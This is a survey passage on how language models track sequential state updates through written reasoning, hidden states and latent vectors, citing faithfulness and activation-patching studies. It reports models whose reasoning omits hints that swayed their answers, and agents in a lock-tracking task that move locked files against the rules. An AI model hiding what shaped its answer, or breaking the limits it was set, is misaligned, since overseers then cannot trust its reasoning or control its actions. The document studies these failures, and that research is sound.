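Without written reasoning, the model's accuracy was close to chance after two swaps on the line. With written reasoning, accuracy was about the same after ten swaps as after one, whereas pⁿ would fall with each swap. One reason may be that some errors in the order of the three people leave the answer unchanged, because the question concerns only two of them.

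The lights are the clearest example of how the type of update matters. A switch turns a light on or off regardless of its previous state, so the next switch that controls the light erases any error in its state, just as a program overwrites a variable. Guo, Fang and colleagues found the same difference in newer models. When a value had simply been overwritten 256 times, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the current value in all 36 cases.

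GPT-4o scored at least 0.96 on all three tasks after ten updates, with or without the instruction to reason. Rezaee and colleagues found that it wrote longer answers for longer sequences in both conditions (correlations of 0.85 and 0.91). It probably wrote out its reasoning even without the instruction, so its high scores are not good evidence that it tracked ten updates internally.

### When a model can recover

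If a model can correct a wrong state, accuracy no longer has to fall towards zero. Let e be the chance that a correct state becomes wrong at a given step, and c the chance that the model corrects a wrong one. After n steps, the state is correct with probability

c/(c + e) + e/(c + e) · (1 − c − e)ⁿ

With c = 0, this is pⁿ again. With e = 0.01 and c = 0.1, it levels off at 91%. Even a fairly small chance of correction makes a large difference, provided that chance stays constant as the text grows.

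When the updates are swaps, a model can't correct a wrong state by continuing from it. It needs another source, such as the original updates, a second attempt or a correct checkpoint. In the pilot test by Guo, Fang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got four out of four answers right when given a correct list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations. Without the list, they had got none and two right, respectively. Starting again from the first update is less promising, since the second attempt has as many chances to go wrong as the first. It is better to catch an error soon after it happens.

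One way is to repeat each step and take a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that samples answers to a single step until one of them leads by k votes. If there are only two possible answers and the model is right with probability p, the wrong one wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a million steps, so a million-step task would succeed 36% of the time. A lead of four raises the success rate to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

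Voting works only if the model is right more often than it is wrong. On the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, more votes make the wrong answer more certain. Pushkin and Abbé therefore have the model look ahead when its answers disagree. Starting from the current state and the one before, the model predicts eight moves at a time, and the method counts how many of these predictions support each candidate for the current move. A bad move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, giving the model a chance to notice the mistake and change the move. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

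| Pieces per side | Moves | Single steps | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Telling a model to check its own work is less reliable. Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify the previous total and recalculate it if necessary before each new addition. Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then fell more steeply. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

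In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), models trained to think corrected themselves without being told to in roughly 21% to 55% of their responses, compared with 3% to 15% for other models. These figures don't measure how often the self-corrections fixed a real mistake.

Models may also be less likely to correct errors in long texts, where correction matters most. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that adding context to hard mathematics problems made models check their work less often and less effectively. An added instruction to check everything again at the end of the reasoning recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it worked better without the extra context, even though the reasoning to check was identical.

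## Whether the model uses what it has written

A wrong state can cause errors in later ones only if the model uses it, as Serval's counting model used the wrong count in its text. A model could instead write out a list of states but get its answer some other way, in which case the list would not affect the answer.

### Correct steps and used steps

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. For an update chain, this covers whether a step is correct and, separately, whether the model causally uses it.

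In the swap example, the true row after the second swap is BCADE and the final row is ACBDE. The table shows four possible models. In each case, someone changes the row the model wrote after the second swap, then lets the model continue.

| Row the model wrote | Its answer | Row after the edit | Answer after the edit | The written row was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCADE | ACBDE | BCDAE | DCBAE | correct and used |
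| BCADE | ACBDE | BCDAE | ACBDE | correct but unused |
| BCDAE | DCBAE | BCADE | ACBDE | wrong but used |
| BCDAE | ACBDE | BCADE | ACBDE | wrong and unused |

The two models that write BCADE produce identical text until someone edits it, so comparing their rows with the correct rows would not show that one of the models ignores what it writes.

The edit must be one that would change the answer if the model used what it wrote. If the question is only which object ends up in place 5, the answer is E with either row, so an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model used the row.

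A model can also use some steps in a chain and ignore others. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small Qwen model to do long multiplication in writing, then replaced single intermediate results with random numbers. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was working out 8493 × 7, it wrote 59471 instead of 59451, which is the correct result with a carry of 4. But when the model multiplied a number by 1, it copied the number whatever the carry was, so the carry of 0 it had originally written was correct but unused.

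### Testing written steps by changing them

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several tests that researchers still use. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake, replaced the text with dots, or reworded it in case the exact wording carried hidden information. Other researchers swap in reasoning from a different problem. Applied to the three swaps, the main tests look like this:

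| Test | Change to the text | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | The text stops at BACDE and the model must answer | Did the model need the later steps? |
| Insert a mistake | BCADE becomes BCDAE and the model continues | Does it continue from the written row? |
| Filler | Dots replace all the rows | Are extra tokens enough on their own? |
| Swap | Rows from another list of swaps replace the model's own | Does the answer follow the text or the problem? |

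Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Truncating the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on algebra problems but fewer than 10% on three sets of science questions. The model already got 82% to 96% of those science questions right without reasoning, so it had little need for the written steps.

How often the answer changes also depends on the type of edit. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), replacing a word with its opposite changed the answer in 8% of cases, while paraphrasing changed it in 16%, partly because the paraphrases altered much of the text. Update chains allow a stricter test because the researcher can work out exactly what the answer should be after an edit.

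*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) used this kind of test to compare text editing with activation patching. The models followed two to six links between made-up names, writing down each name they reached. Changing a written name led Qwen3-4B to the predicted new answer 88.2% of the time. Copying in the activations for the other name, without changing the text, led it to that answer 76.9% of the time.

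The researchers conclude that text editing overstates how much models use their steps. Patching probably understates it, since patching the original fact in the prompt, which should have been enough to change the answer, changed it as predicted only 83% of the time.

### When a model needs its steps

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning in most tasks. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) found the opposite for a task much like the swap example. The models tracked four letters in four boxes through 2 to 24 swaps, writing the full row after each one. Xin replaced one row with a wrong but possible row and checked whether the rest of the text and the answer followed from it. The table gives percentages for Qwen3 models with thinking mode off.

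| Parameters | Correct after 24 swaps, with writing | Correct after 4 or more swaps, without writing | Followed the edited row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3 | 4 | 18 |
| 1.7 billion | 45 | 5 | 85 |
| 4 billion | 85 | 5 | 91 |
| 8 billion | 69 | 5 | 94 |
| 14 billion | 99.7 | 4 | 99.6 |

Guessing would be right 4% of the time, so none of these models could track even four swaps without writing. None of the 25 models Xin tested returned to the true row in more than 6% of cases.

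The low figure for the smallest model doesn't show that it ignored its text, because a model that makes many mistakes can't follow an edit correctly either. Xin tried to account for this by using only problems where the model had been right up to the edited step, and larger models still followed the edit more often. But following the edit also requires getting every later swap right. When the more capable models didn't follow the edit, they mostly gave a different wrong row, which is what ordinary mistakes would produce.

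These results are compatible with those of Lanham and colleagues if models rely on written steps mainly when they can't solve the problem without them. With only two swaps, the largest Qwen3 model in the table was right 58% of the time without writing, compared with 9% for the smallest, so its dependence on written steps may disappear first on problems this short.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Google's Gemma 2 9B got 99% of a set of logic problems right, but corrupting its written steps made it more confident in the right answer. The researchers also found, across several models and tasks, that corrupting steps in roughly the last 15% to 30% of a chain made little difference or even helped. By that point, the model may have been able to do the rest in a single pass.

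### Do findings about hidden hints carry over?

The best-known evidence of unfaithful reasoning comes from a different kind of test. Researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as the answer a professor supposedly favors. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

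These figures measure whether a model discloses an influence, not whether it uses its written steps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

A hint lets the model answer without doing the steps. A long list of swaps normally doesn't, so these findings probably don't carry over to ordinary update chains. They might if the prompt also contained a claim about the final row, because the model could then copy that row and write steps that lead to it, however many swaps there were. Neither Xin nor Young tested this.

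### What filler tokens add

Replacing the written states with dots tests whether the model benefits only from having more tokens to compute with. Lanham et al. (2023) found no gain from dots, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use them.

The main task was to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit when carries are ignored. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the digits of the last three add up to 10 in both places. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a small four-layer transformer got every answer right with dots and 66% without them. It can use the dots to try many pairs at once. At each dot, one layer adds a pair of numbers, and the next checks whether a third number completes the sum.

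Dots don't help with a long chain in which each step needs the result of the last, because they give the model more places to compute without adding layers or carrying results back to the first layer.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that with polynomially many filler tokens, an idealized transformer of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC0. It still can't track five objects at every length unless TC0 = NC1. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that this also holds for softmax attention and for vectors of different lengths, as long as precision grows with the input. To get more depth, the model has to run its layers repeatedly. A survey, *Looped Transformers* (2026), concludes that padding adds workspace and recurrence adds sequential depth.

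Learning to use dots is also hard. Pfau and colleagues' models learned only when their training also included written solutions whose steps could be done in parallel. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. When the steps in the written solutions depended on earlier ones, the models failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

Some large models now gain from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested problems such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Each value in these problems depends on the last, but the chain is short enough to fit into the layers of one pass. Filler can help with such short chains, but it can't extend them indefinitely as written states can.

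### Locks that change in the background

In tests like Xin's, the model gets all the updates at once. An agent, a model that acts over several turns, receives them as it goes, and its earlier reasoning may no longer be in the text. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied how this affects Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

The agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one, and the report must be locked at the end. It starts with a list of which files are locked and can issue one command per turn. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The agent learns which file changed, but not whether that file is now locked.

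Each lock is therefore a parity problem. The agent can also look up a lock, but this uses up one of its eight turns.

Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt. The events and commands always stayed in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked one.

| Before each command | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns |
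|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Commands | 22.8 | 28.5 | 15.2 |
| Reasoning | Commands | 1.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Reasoning | Commands and short replies | 2.3 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | Commands, replies and reasoning | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Generating reasoning at each step cut Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Also keeping its old reasoning cut the rate by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. The agent's success rate on the whole task rose from 44% to about 75%, so it didn't avoid violations by doing less. Keeping old reasoning helped more in the longer episodes, which had seven toggles, where it cut the violation rate by 2.8 points.

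But most of the violations without reasoning had little to do with tracking updates. Qwen3-8B committed 112 of them on log files. In 106 of those cases, the last lock value in the text was "locked" and nothing had toggled the file since, but the agent tried to move it anyway. So the 20.9 points are mostly evidence that reasoning helps the agent obey a rule, and much weaker evidence that it helps with update chains.

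Agents benefited more from their earlier text when they didn't reason before answering. Mouseli and Moayedi replayed 400 decisions from earlier episodes and had the agent answer without reasoning first. Keeping its earlier replies and reasoning reduced violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B's violations fell partly because it moved fewer files, leaving some in place that it should have moved.

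### Outdated notes

An *outdated note*, one that was correct when the agent wrote it but is wrong after a later update, can do harm. This differs from self-conditioning, where a model's earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes.

Mouseli and Moayedi tested the effect of such notes at 75 points for each model where its latest note correctly described a log file as unlocked. The notes here are the short replies from earlier turns, without the full reasoning. They ran each decision with and without a new announcement that the background job had toggled that file. Moving the file is allowed and helps with the task unless the toggle has locked it, which also makes the note outdated. The table shows how often the agent tried to move or delete the file.

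| Agent | Qwen3-8B, no toggle | Qwen3-8B, toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, no toggle | Qwen3.5-9B, toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no notes | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No reasoning, notes | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Reasoning, no notes | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Reasoning, notes | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it had the outdated notes, compared with 10 when it had none. The notes made it much more likely to move the file, and the toggle barely reduced that. The toggle affected Qwen3.5-9B more, and outdated notes did not increase its mistakes.

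Reasoning made both models respond more to the toggle, with or without notes. Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 cases. In all of them, the background job had toggled the same file before. In 11 of the 21, the model wrote that the lock had been toggled "again" but still concluded that the file was unlocked. When the researchers labeled each announcement as a separate event, such mistakes fell from 26 to 13 in a new run. Qwen3.5-9B made almost no such mistakes when it had both reasoning and notes, often because it looked up the lock first.

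### Does the action follow the reasoning?

Mouseli and Moayedi next varied the text just before the command in 400 saved prompts. The table shows the number of violations and, after the slash, the number of attempts to move or delete a file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 / 43 | 21 / 52 |
| Dots, as many as the tokens in its own reasoning | 27 / 58 | 21 / 53 |
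| Its reasoning for another history | 23 / 28 | 10 / 25 |
| An accurate table of every lock and location | 32 / 101 | 20 / 128 |
| Its own reasoning for this history | 3 / 52 | 2 / 46 |

Dots made little difference, so extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit. Reasoning about another history didn't lower the rate per attempt either, so the content of the reasoning about this particular history matters.

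Surprisingly, Qwen3-8B committed more violations with the accurate table than with no text at all. The table lowered the violation rate per attempt, but it also led the agents to attempt more moves and Qwen3-8B to check fewer locks. The agent often didn't act on the table's correct entries. The agent's own reasoning seems to help partly by connecting the state to a permitted command.

To test whether the model's action follows its written reasoning or the history, the researchers built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started locked, and nothing later in either history changed that lock. They had the model reason about each history, then swapped the two pieces of reasoning. When Qwen3-8B was given the locked history with the reasoning from the unlocked one, it tried to move the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. It never did so with its own reasoning about the locked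 history.

Even when the file really was unlocked, the model often chose another command and moved the file in only 45 pairs, close to the 43 after the swap. So once the reasoning was held fixed, changing the history made almost no difference. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly, moving the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the swap.

The next test used pairs in which the background job had toggled the file once. Qwen3-8B still followed the reasoning it was given. It moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs after a swap, compared with 4 when it had its own reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the swap raised the number only from 7 to 12 of 303 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved these files after reasoning, whether they were locked or not.

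When the researchers edited only the explicit statements about a file's lock in finished reasoning, the effect was far smaller than when they swapped the whole text. The decision to move the file changed in only one pair. One edited text listed a file as unlocked but still included an instruction for the agent not to touch it.

Xin's models followed edited states because they had to write the remaining steps after the edit. Mouseli and Moayedi edited the lock after the model had written its plan, when it may no longer have needed the lock value. The timing of an edit can therefore affect whether a written state counts as causally used.

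### Asking the agent about the state

Asking an agent without reasoning whether a file is locked might seem like a way to learn what it is acting on. Mouseli and Moayedi compared the probabilities that the model gave to "locked" and "unlocked". They measured how well these separated locked files from unlocked ones using AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

| Last lock value in the text | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning |
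|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still current | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Outdated | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Qwen3-8B's score of 0.28 is well below chance, which means it tended to give the outdated value. Reasoning largely corrected this. Reasoning did not improve Qwen3.5-9B's answers about outdated values, but it greatly reduced that model's violations. In the toggled pairs, it cut Qwen3.5-9B's moves of locked files from 98 to 7, while moves of unlocked files stayed about the same, at 13 and 12. Reasoning seems to have made the model more cautious about these files without making it better at tracking them.

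A model can also answer correctly about the state and still act unsafely. Without reasoning, most of Qwen3-8B's violations involved files whose last stated value was still current, even though it answered questions about such values almost perfectly. Activation patching showed that its answer about the lock depended on different parts of the text than its command did.

### Computation or memory?

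In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi argue that when an agent reasons at each step, most of the benefit comes from the new reasoning and little from keeping the old. Their results support this for short episodes, but old notes had little chance to matter because every event stayed in the prompt. The agent could always work out the locks again from the start, with only three toggles to track. The researchers acknowledge that old reasoning may matter more when the earlier events are no longer available.

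Even in this setup, the old reasoning seems to have served as memory. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn without access to its old reasoning, but only about 3,600 with it. Its violation rate was similar either way, so it could apparently reuse earlier conclusions and write less.

In longer tasks, memory can affect whether the model succeeds at all. It did when Guo, Fang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct checkpoint, and when Pai and Xian deleted their model's earlier reasoning.

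A single block of reasoning also serves as both computation and memory. In the test with 400 saved prompts, Qwen3-8B's reasoning had a median length of 1,717 tokens. If the model writes early in its reasoning that a file is locked, it can read that again when it chooses a command. Over a long chain of dependent updates, this text is the memory that lets a transformer keep computing, even if the agent deletes it before the next turn.

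An experiment could separate these roles better by removing old events from the prompt and disabling the command that looks up a lock. Some agents would keep their notes and others would lose them, but all would reason before each command and have the same token limit. If notes matter only because they save work, agents without notes should do about as well as agents with them when the old events are still in the prompt, given enough tokens. When the events are gone, only agents with notes can know the locks' states, so their advantage would measure how well the notes work as memory. Varying the number of toggles since the last note would show how well the agent can update it.

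The other experiment would test memory within a block of reasoning. A model would track a long list of swaps that stayed in view. After it wrote each row, the researchers would replace that row with the same number of dots and have the model process the text again, so that no trace of the row remained in the activations. In a comparison run, they would replace every row except the latest. Both runs would have the same number of tokens and layers. If the model succeeded only when it could see the latest row, it would be using that row as memory. If it did equally well in both runs, it would not need the written rows to track the swaps.

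## What the hidden states hold while the text is written

Editing a written row shows whether a model uses it, but later tokens can also attend to the *hidden states*, the vectors that the model computed while writing that row. Despite their name, these vectors may not contain the state that the model is tracking.

### Three possibilities

Suppose a model writes the rows BACDE, BCADE and ACBDE for the three swaps. It might recompute each row from the last written row and the next swap. It might also carry a copy of the current row in its hidden states. Or it might have worked out the final row before writing any of them.

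Probes and patches can tell these apart. In the table, the edit changes BCADE to BCDAE after the model has written it.

| Test | Recomputes from the text | Carries its own row | Has the answer early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the final row before the writing starts | chance | chance | finds ACBDE |
| Probe for the true second row after the edit | chance | finds BCADE | could go either way |
| Answer after the edit | DCBAE | ACBDE | ACBDE |
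| Patch the hidden states at earlier rows, with the text unchanged | same answer | answer can change | answer can change |

A model could also mix these methods, for example by reaching the answer early when a problem is short and relying on the text when it is long.

### Chains of dependent updates

For long chains of swaps, the evidence mostly suggests that models recompute the row from the text. Xin's models rarely returned to the true row after an edit, though they should often have done so if they had kept their own copy of the row or had the answer from the start. Zhang and colleagues' small model also depended on the last written state, unless it had been trained on text with errors.

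Probing gives similar evidence. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models' hidden states for the final answer as the models wrote out their reasoning. On tasks that combine several steps, early hidden states could be almost useless for predicting the precise answer, which became reliably readable only in the last one or two steps. On simpler tasks, they could already contain a rough version of the answer. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly support the next local step.

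What counts as a simple task depends on the model. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) tested models on addition and subtraction without letting them write out the steps. Qwen2.5-72B solved more than half of the five-step problems, while models with about 7 billion parameters could hardly solve problems with several steps unless they had special training. If a large model can finish a short sum in a single pass, a probe may find the answer before the model writes the steps, but that wouldn't show that the same model could track 500 swaps in a single pass.

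The model may also reach the early answer by a method that fails on swaps. In their survey of multi-step reasoning, Pan and colleagues describe models that did arithmetic internally as if the order of operations didn't matter. This worked on problems with a fixed template, but accuracy collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

### Moving hidden states into a direct answer

A different kind of experiment seems to show that hidden states contain much more than the text. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B twice on each of 1,319 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, prompting once for step-by-step reasoning and once for only the answer. They then copied the hidden state of a single token from the written chain into the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same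 layer, and let the model continue.

Llama got 84.6% of the questions right with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. For 99.5% of the questions, at least one copied hidden state led to the right answer. That includes all but six of the roughly 200 questions Llama got wrong with written reasoning. Qwen's results were similar.

"At least one" is an easy standard to meet because the researchers tried every token in the chain at about half of the layers, often making thousands of attempts per question. On average, about 20% to 34% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the depth of the layer.

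What the model wrote after the patch matters even more. These are the figures for Llama:

| Text after the patch | Attempts with the right answer |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning in sentences | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

When the patched model gave only an answer, it did little better than the 8.7% it achieved without a patch. Successful patches usually made it write out steps, despite the instruction not to. So the copied hidden state often seems to have started a new calculation instead of supplying a finished answer.

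The positions of the successful patches fit this reading. For Llama, hidden states from the first quarter of the chain worked 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter, even though that quarter is closest to the answer. When the model had enough room to write, a single choice of relative position and layer in the first quarter, where little of the calculation has been done, solved 71% to 80% of the questions. When the output had to be shorter than 25 tokens, the last quarter worked best, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer.

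The type of token also matters. In Llama, patching hidden states at verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% at the results of calculations. The results would be the written states in an update chain, so one wouldn't expect this gap if the patches mainly transferred a running state.

Recovering answers from failed chains is therefore less surprising than it sounds. A hidden state from before the mistake can start a fresh attempt, and with thousands of attempts, at least one is likely to succeed. The patches do carry useful information, since replacing the successful ones with random vectors of the same length preserved the right answer in only 20.7% of cases. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of information about the particular question from that of a general push to reason in steps. Patches from other questions would be a better control for that.

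### The follow-up on 25 tasks

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks and 9,120 questions. For each question, they sorted the hidden states of the written chain into those that led to the right answer when patched and those that did not. They averaged each group and combined the averages into a direction:

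d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

Here c⁺ is the average of the successful hidden states, and c⁻ is the average of the failed ones. Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt to point along d, without changing its length.

Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, and the models wrote an average of 19 tokens. With written chains, they scored 69% and 77% and wrote an average of 197 and 245 tokens.

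However, the researchers needed the correct answers to build these directions. On a true/false task, sorting hidden states by whether they produce the right answer can amount to sorting them by whether they produce "true" or "false". On Boolean expressions, Llama scored 100% with the direction d and only 7% with the average of the failed hidden states, where guessing would give about 50%. This shows that the chain contains hidden states that can push the model towards either answer, but not that the model could identify the correct one.

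The method also failed when the researchers removed the information about the individual question. Accuracy stayed at about the level of the answer-only prompt when they averaged the directions over a whole task, and when they made a first attempt to predict the direction from that prompt, without the chain or the correct answer.

Only some of the 25 tasks involve updates that depend on each other. Tracking Shuffled Objects is the closest to the swap example. In it, people trade objects in pairs, and the model picks the final holder or object from a list. All columns in the table except the last are percentages.

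| Model and objects | Answer only | Written chain | With direction | Single patches that worked | Tokens, chain / direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 | 33 | 63 | 86 | 16 | 136 / 37 |
| Llama, 5 | 16 | 58 | 72 | 10 | 210 / 45 |
| Llama, 7 | 16 | 45 | 56 | 8 | 307 / 51 |
| Qwen, 3 | 27 | 82 | 85 | 12 | 214 / 15 |
| Qwen, 5 | 19 | 84 | 77 | 8 | 321 / 24 |
| Qwen, 7 | 13 | 74 | 62 | 7 | 467 / 24 |

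Random guessing would be correct about 33%, 20% and 14% of the time for three, five and seven objects. Single patches were correct less often, partly because runs with no readable answer counted as failures. Each question had hundreds of patches and only a few options, so some patches would produce the right answer by chance. These results therefore give little reason to think that a typical hidden state in the chain holds the final arrangement.

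The direction also helped less as the number of objects grew, and for Qwen the written chain was better with five and seven objects. Part of that gap comes from questions where no patch worked, which Mehrafarin and Konstas counted as wrong. For Qwen with seven objects, these made up one question in five. The models still wrote 15 to 51 tokens on average, enough for some intermediate steps, so even the successes do not show that a whole update chain ran inside the network.

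### Decisions before the reasoning starts

Better evidence for early answers comes from work on single decisions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, such as a search function, or respond without one. They trained probes on hidden states from just before the first token of reasoning.

The best probes for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks had AUROCs above 0.90, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Prediction got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly perfect by the end. The decision decoded before the reasoning matched the one decoded at the end more than 80% of the time.

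To test whether this signal affects the decision, the researchers computed the average difference between hidden states that led to a tool call and those that did not. They added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model ran, using 100 new examples for each test. At the strongest setting, the results were as follows:

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
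|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Intervening with a direction from an unrelated true/false task changed no decisions. When the original intervention changed a decision, the written reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally wrote that it couldn't play the song. With the added vector, it wrote that the volume tool must be what the user wanted, then set the volume to 100.

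The researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning, which could have changed the outcome along the way, so the intervention doesn't isolate what was determined beforehand. A stricter test would alter the hidden state only before the first reasoning token.

These results also provide little evidence about long update chains. Whether to call a tool is one yes-or-no decision that a model can make in a single pass, and the prompt sometimes makes it obvious, for instance when it offers no tools. Finding that a model decides this early therefore doesn't make it more likely that the model also works out the result of a long list of swaps early.

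### Chains of thought made of vectors

Some models reason without words, in a *latent chain of thought*, by feeding a final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Because they write no rows to read back, any intermediate state has to be in the activations, so these models are a useful test of whether a network will keep one there.

Liang and Pan (2026) studied the training method CODI on small transformers, mostly with three layers, in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* CODI trains the same network in two modes, one in which it writes every state and one in which it produces six vectors and then an answer. Training also makes the hidden state just before the answer similar in the two modes.

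The task starts with s₁ = x₁ and then applies

sₖ = sₖ₋₁ · xₖ + 1 (mod 50)

so the new state is the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 7, 12, 9, 3 and 10, the states are:

- s₁ = 7
- s₂ = 7 · 12 + 1 = 85, which leaves 35
- s₃ = 35 · 9 + 1 = 316, which leaves 16
- s₄ = 16 · 3 + 1 = 49
- s₅ = 49 · 10 + 1 = 491, which leaves 41

Liang and Pan used probes and the logit lens to look for the intermediate values. Applied to this example, their findings look like this:

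| Updates | Answer | Intermediate states | States readable in the six vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | 49 | 35, 16 | both, in most training runs |
| 4 | 41 | 35, 16, 49 | 49, sometimes also 16 |

With longer chains of up to 31 updates, again only the last one or two intermediate states appeared. Raising the number of vectors from six to 20 did not reliably reveal more states.

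For two updates, the model used the intermediate state. Liang and Pan took pairs of problems with the same last input but different intermediate states, and copied vectors from one into the other. Copying at the marker just before the six vectors produced the source problem's answer in 90% of cases, and copying at the first vector did so in 80%. The rate was only 0.5% at the fifth vector and zero at the sixth, although a probe could still read the intermediate state there. The model handled the last input differently, fetching it directly when it produced the answer.

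### Why the early states disappear

The model sometimes doesn't need the early states because later updates erase their effect. For example, if the next two inputs after a state s are 10 and 5, the new state is 5(10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6, which is 6 modulo 50 whatever s was. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, so each of them maps at least some different states to the same next state.

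If the modulus is prime, every update is reversible, like a swap, and no state becomes irrelevant in this way. With modulus 41, Liang and Pan found no reliable trace of the intermediate state even for two updates. Accuracy also depended strongly on the modulus. The table gives accuracy percentages for models trained on sequences of up to 32 inputs, averaged over all lengths.

| Modulus | Inputs that merge states | Writes every state | CODI | Answer only |
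|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0 | 100 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 43 (prime) | 0 | 28.7 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| 48 | 66 | 100 | 91.1 | 45.6 |
| 49 | 13 | 100 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 59 | 100 | 44.0 | 25.8 |

CODI also did poorly with modulus 49, which is not prime but has few updates that merge states. Performance therefore seems to depend on how much the updates erase rather than on whether the modulus is prime. The low score for written states with modulus 43 shows that training can fail even when the format makes the task possible.

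Liang and Pan found the same pattern without modular arithmetic, using 50 states and eight arbitrary update rules. When all the rules were reversible, the intermediate states appeared in chains of two to four updates, but not reliably in chains of seven or nine. When some rules merged states, the last intermediate state was still readable in the longer chains.

This suggests that a few vectors may not be able to carry a long chain of swaps, at least with CODI's training method, which gives the vectors no correct values to match. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* provides a correct thought for each part of the input during training, which may be one reason its models could carry a state much further.

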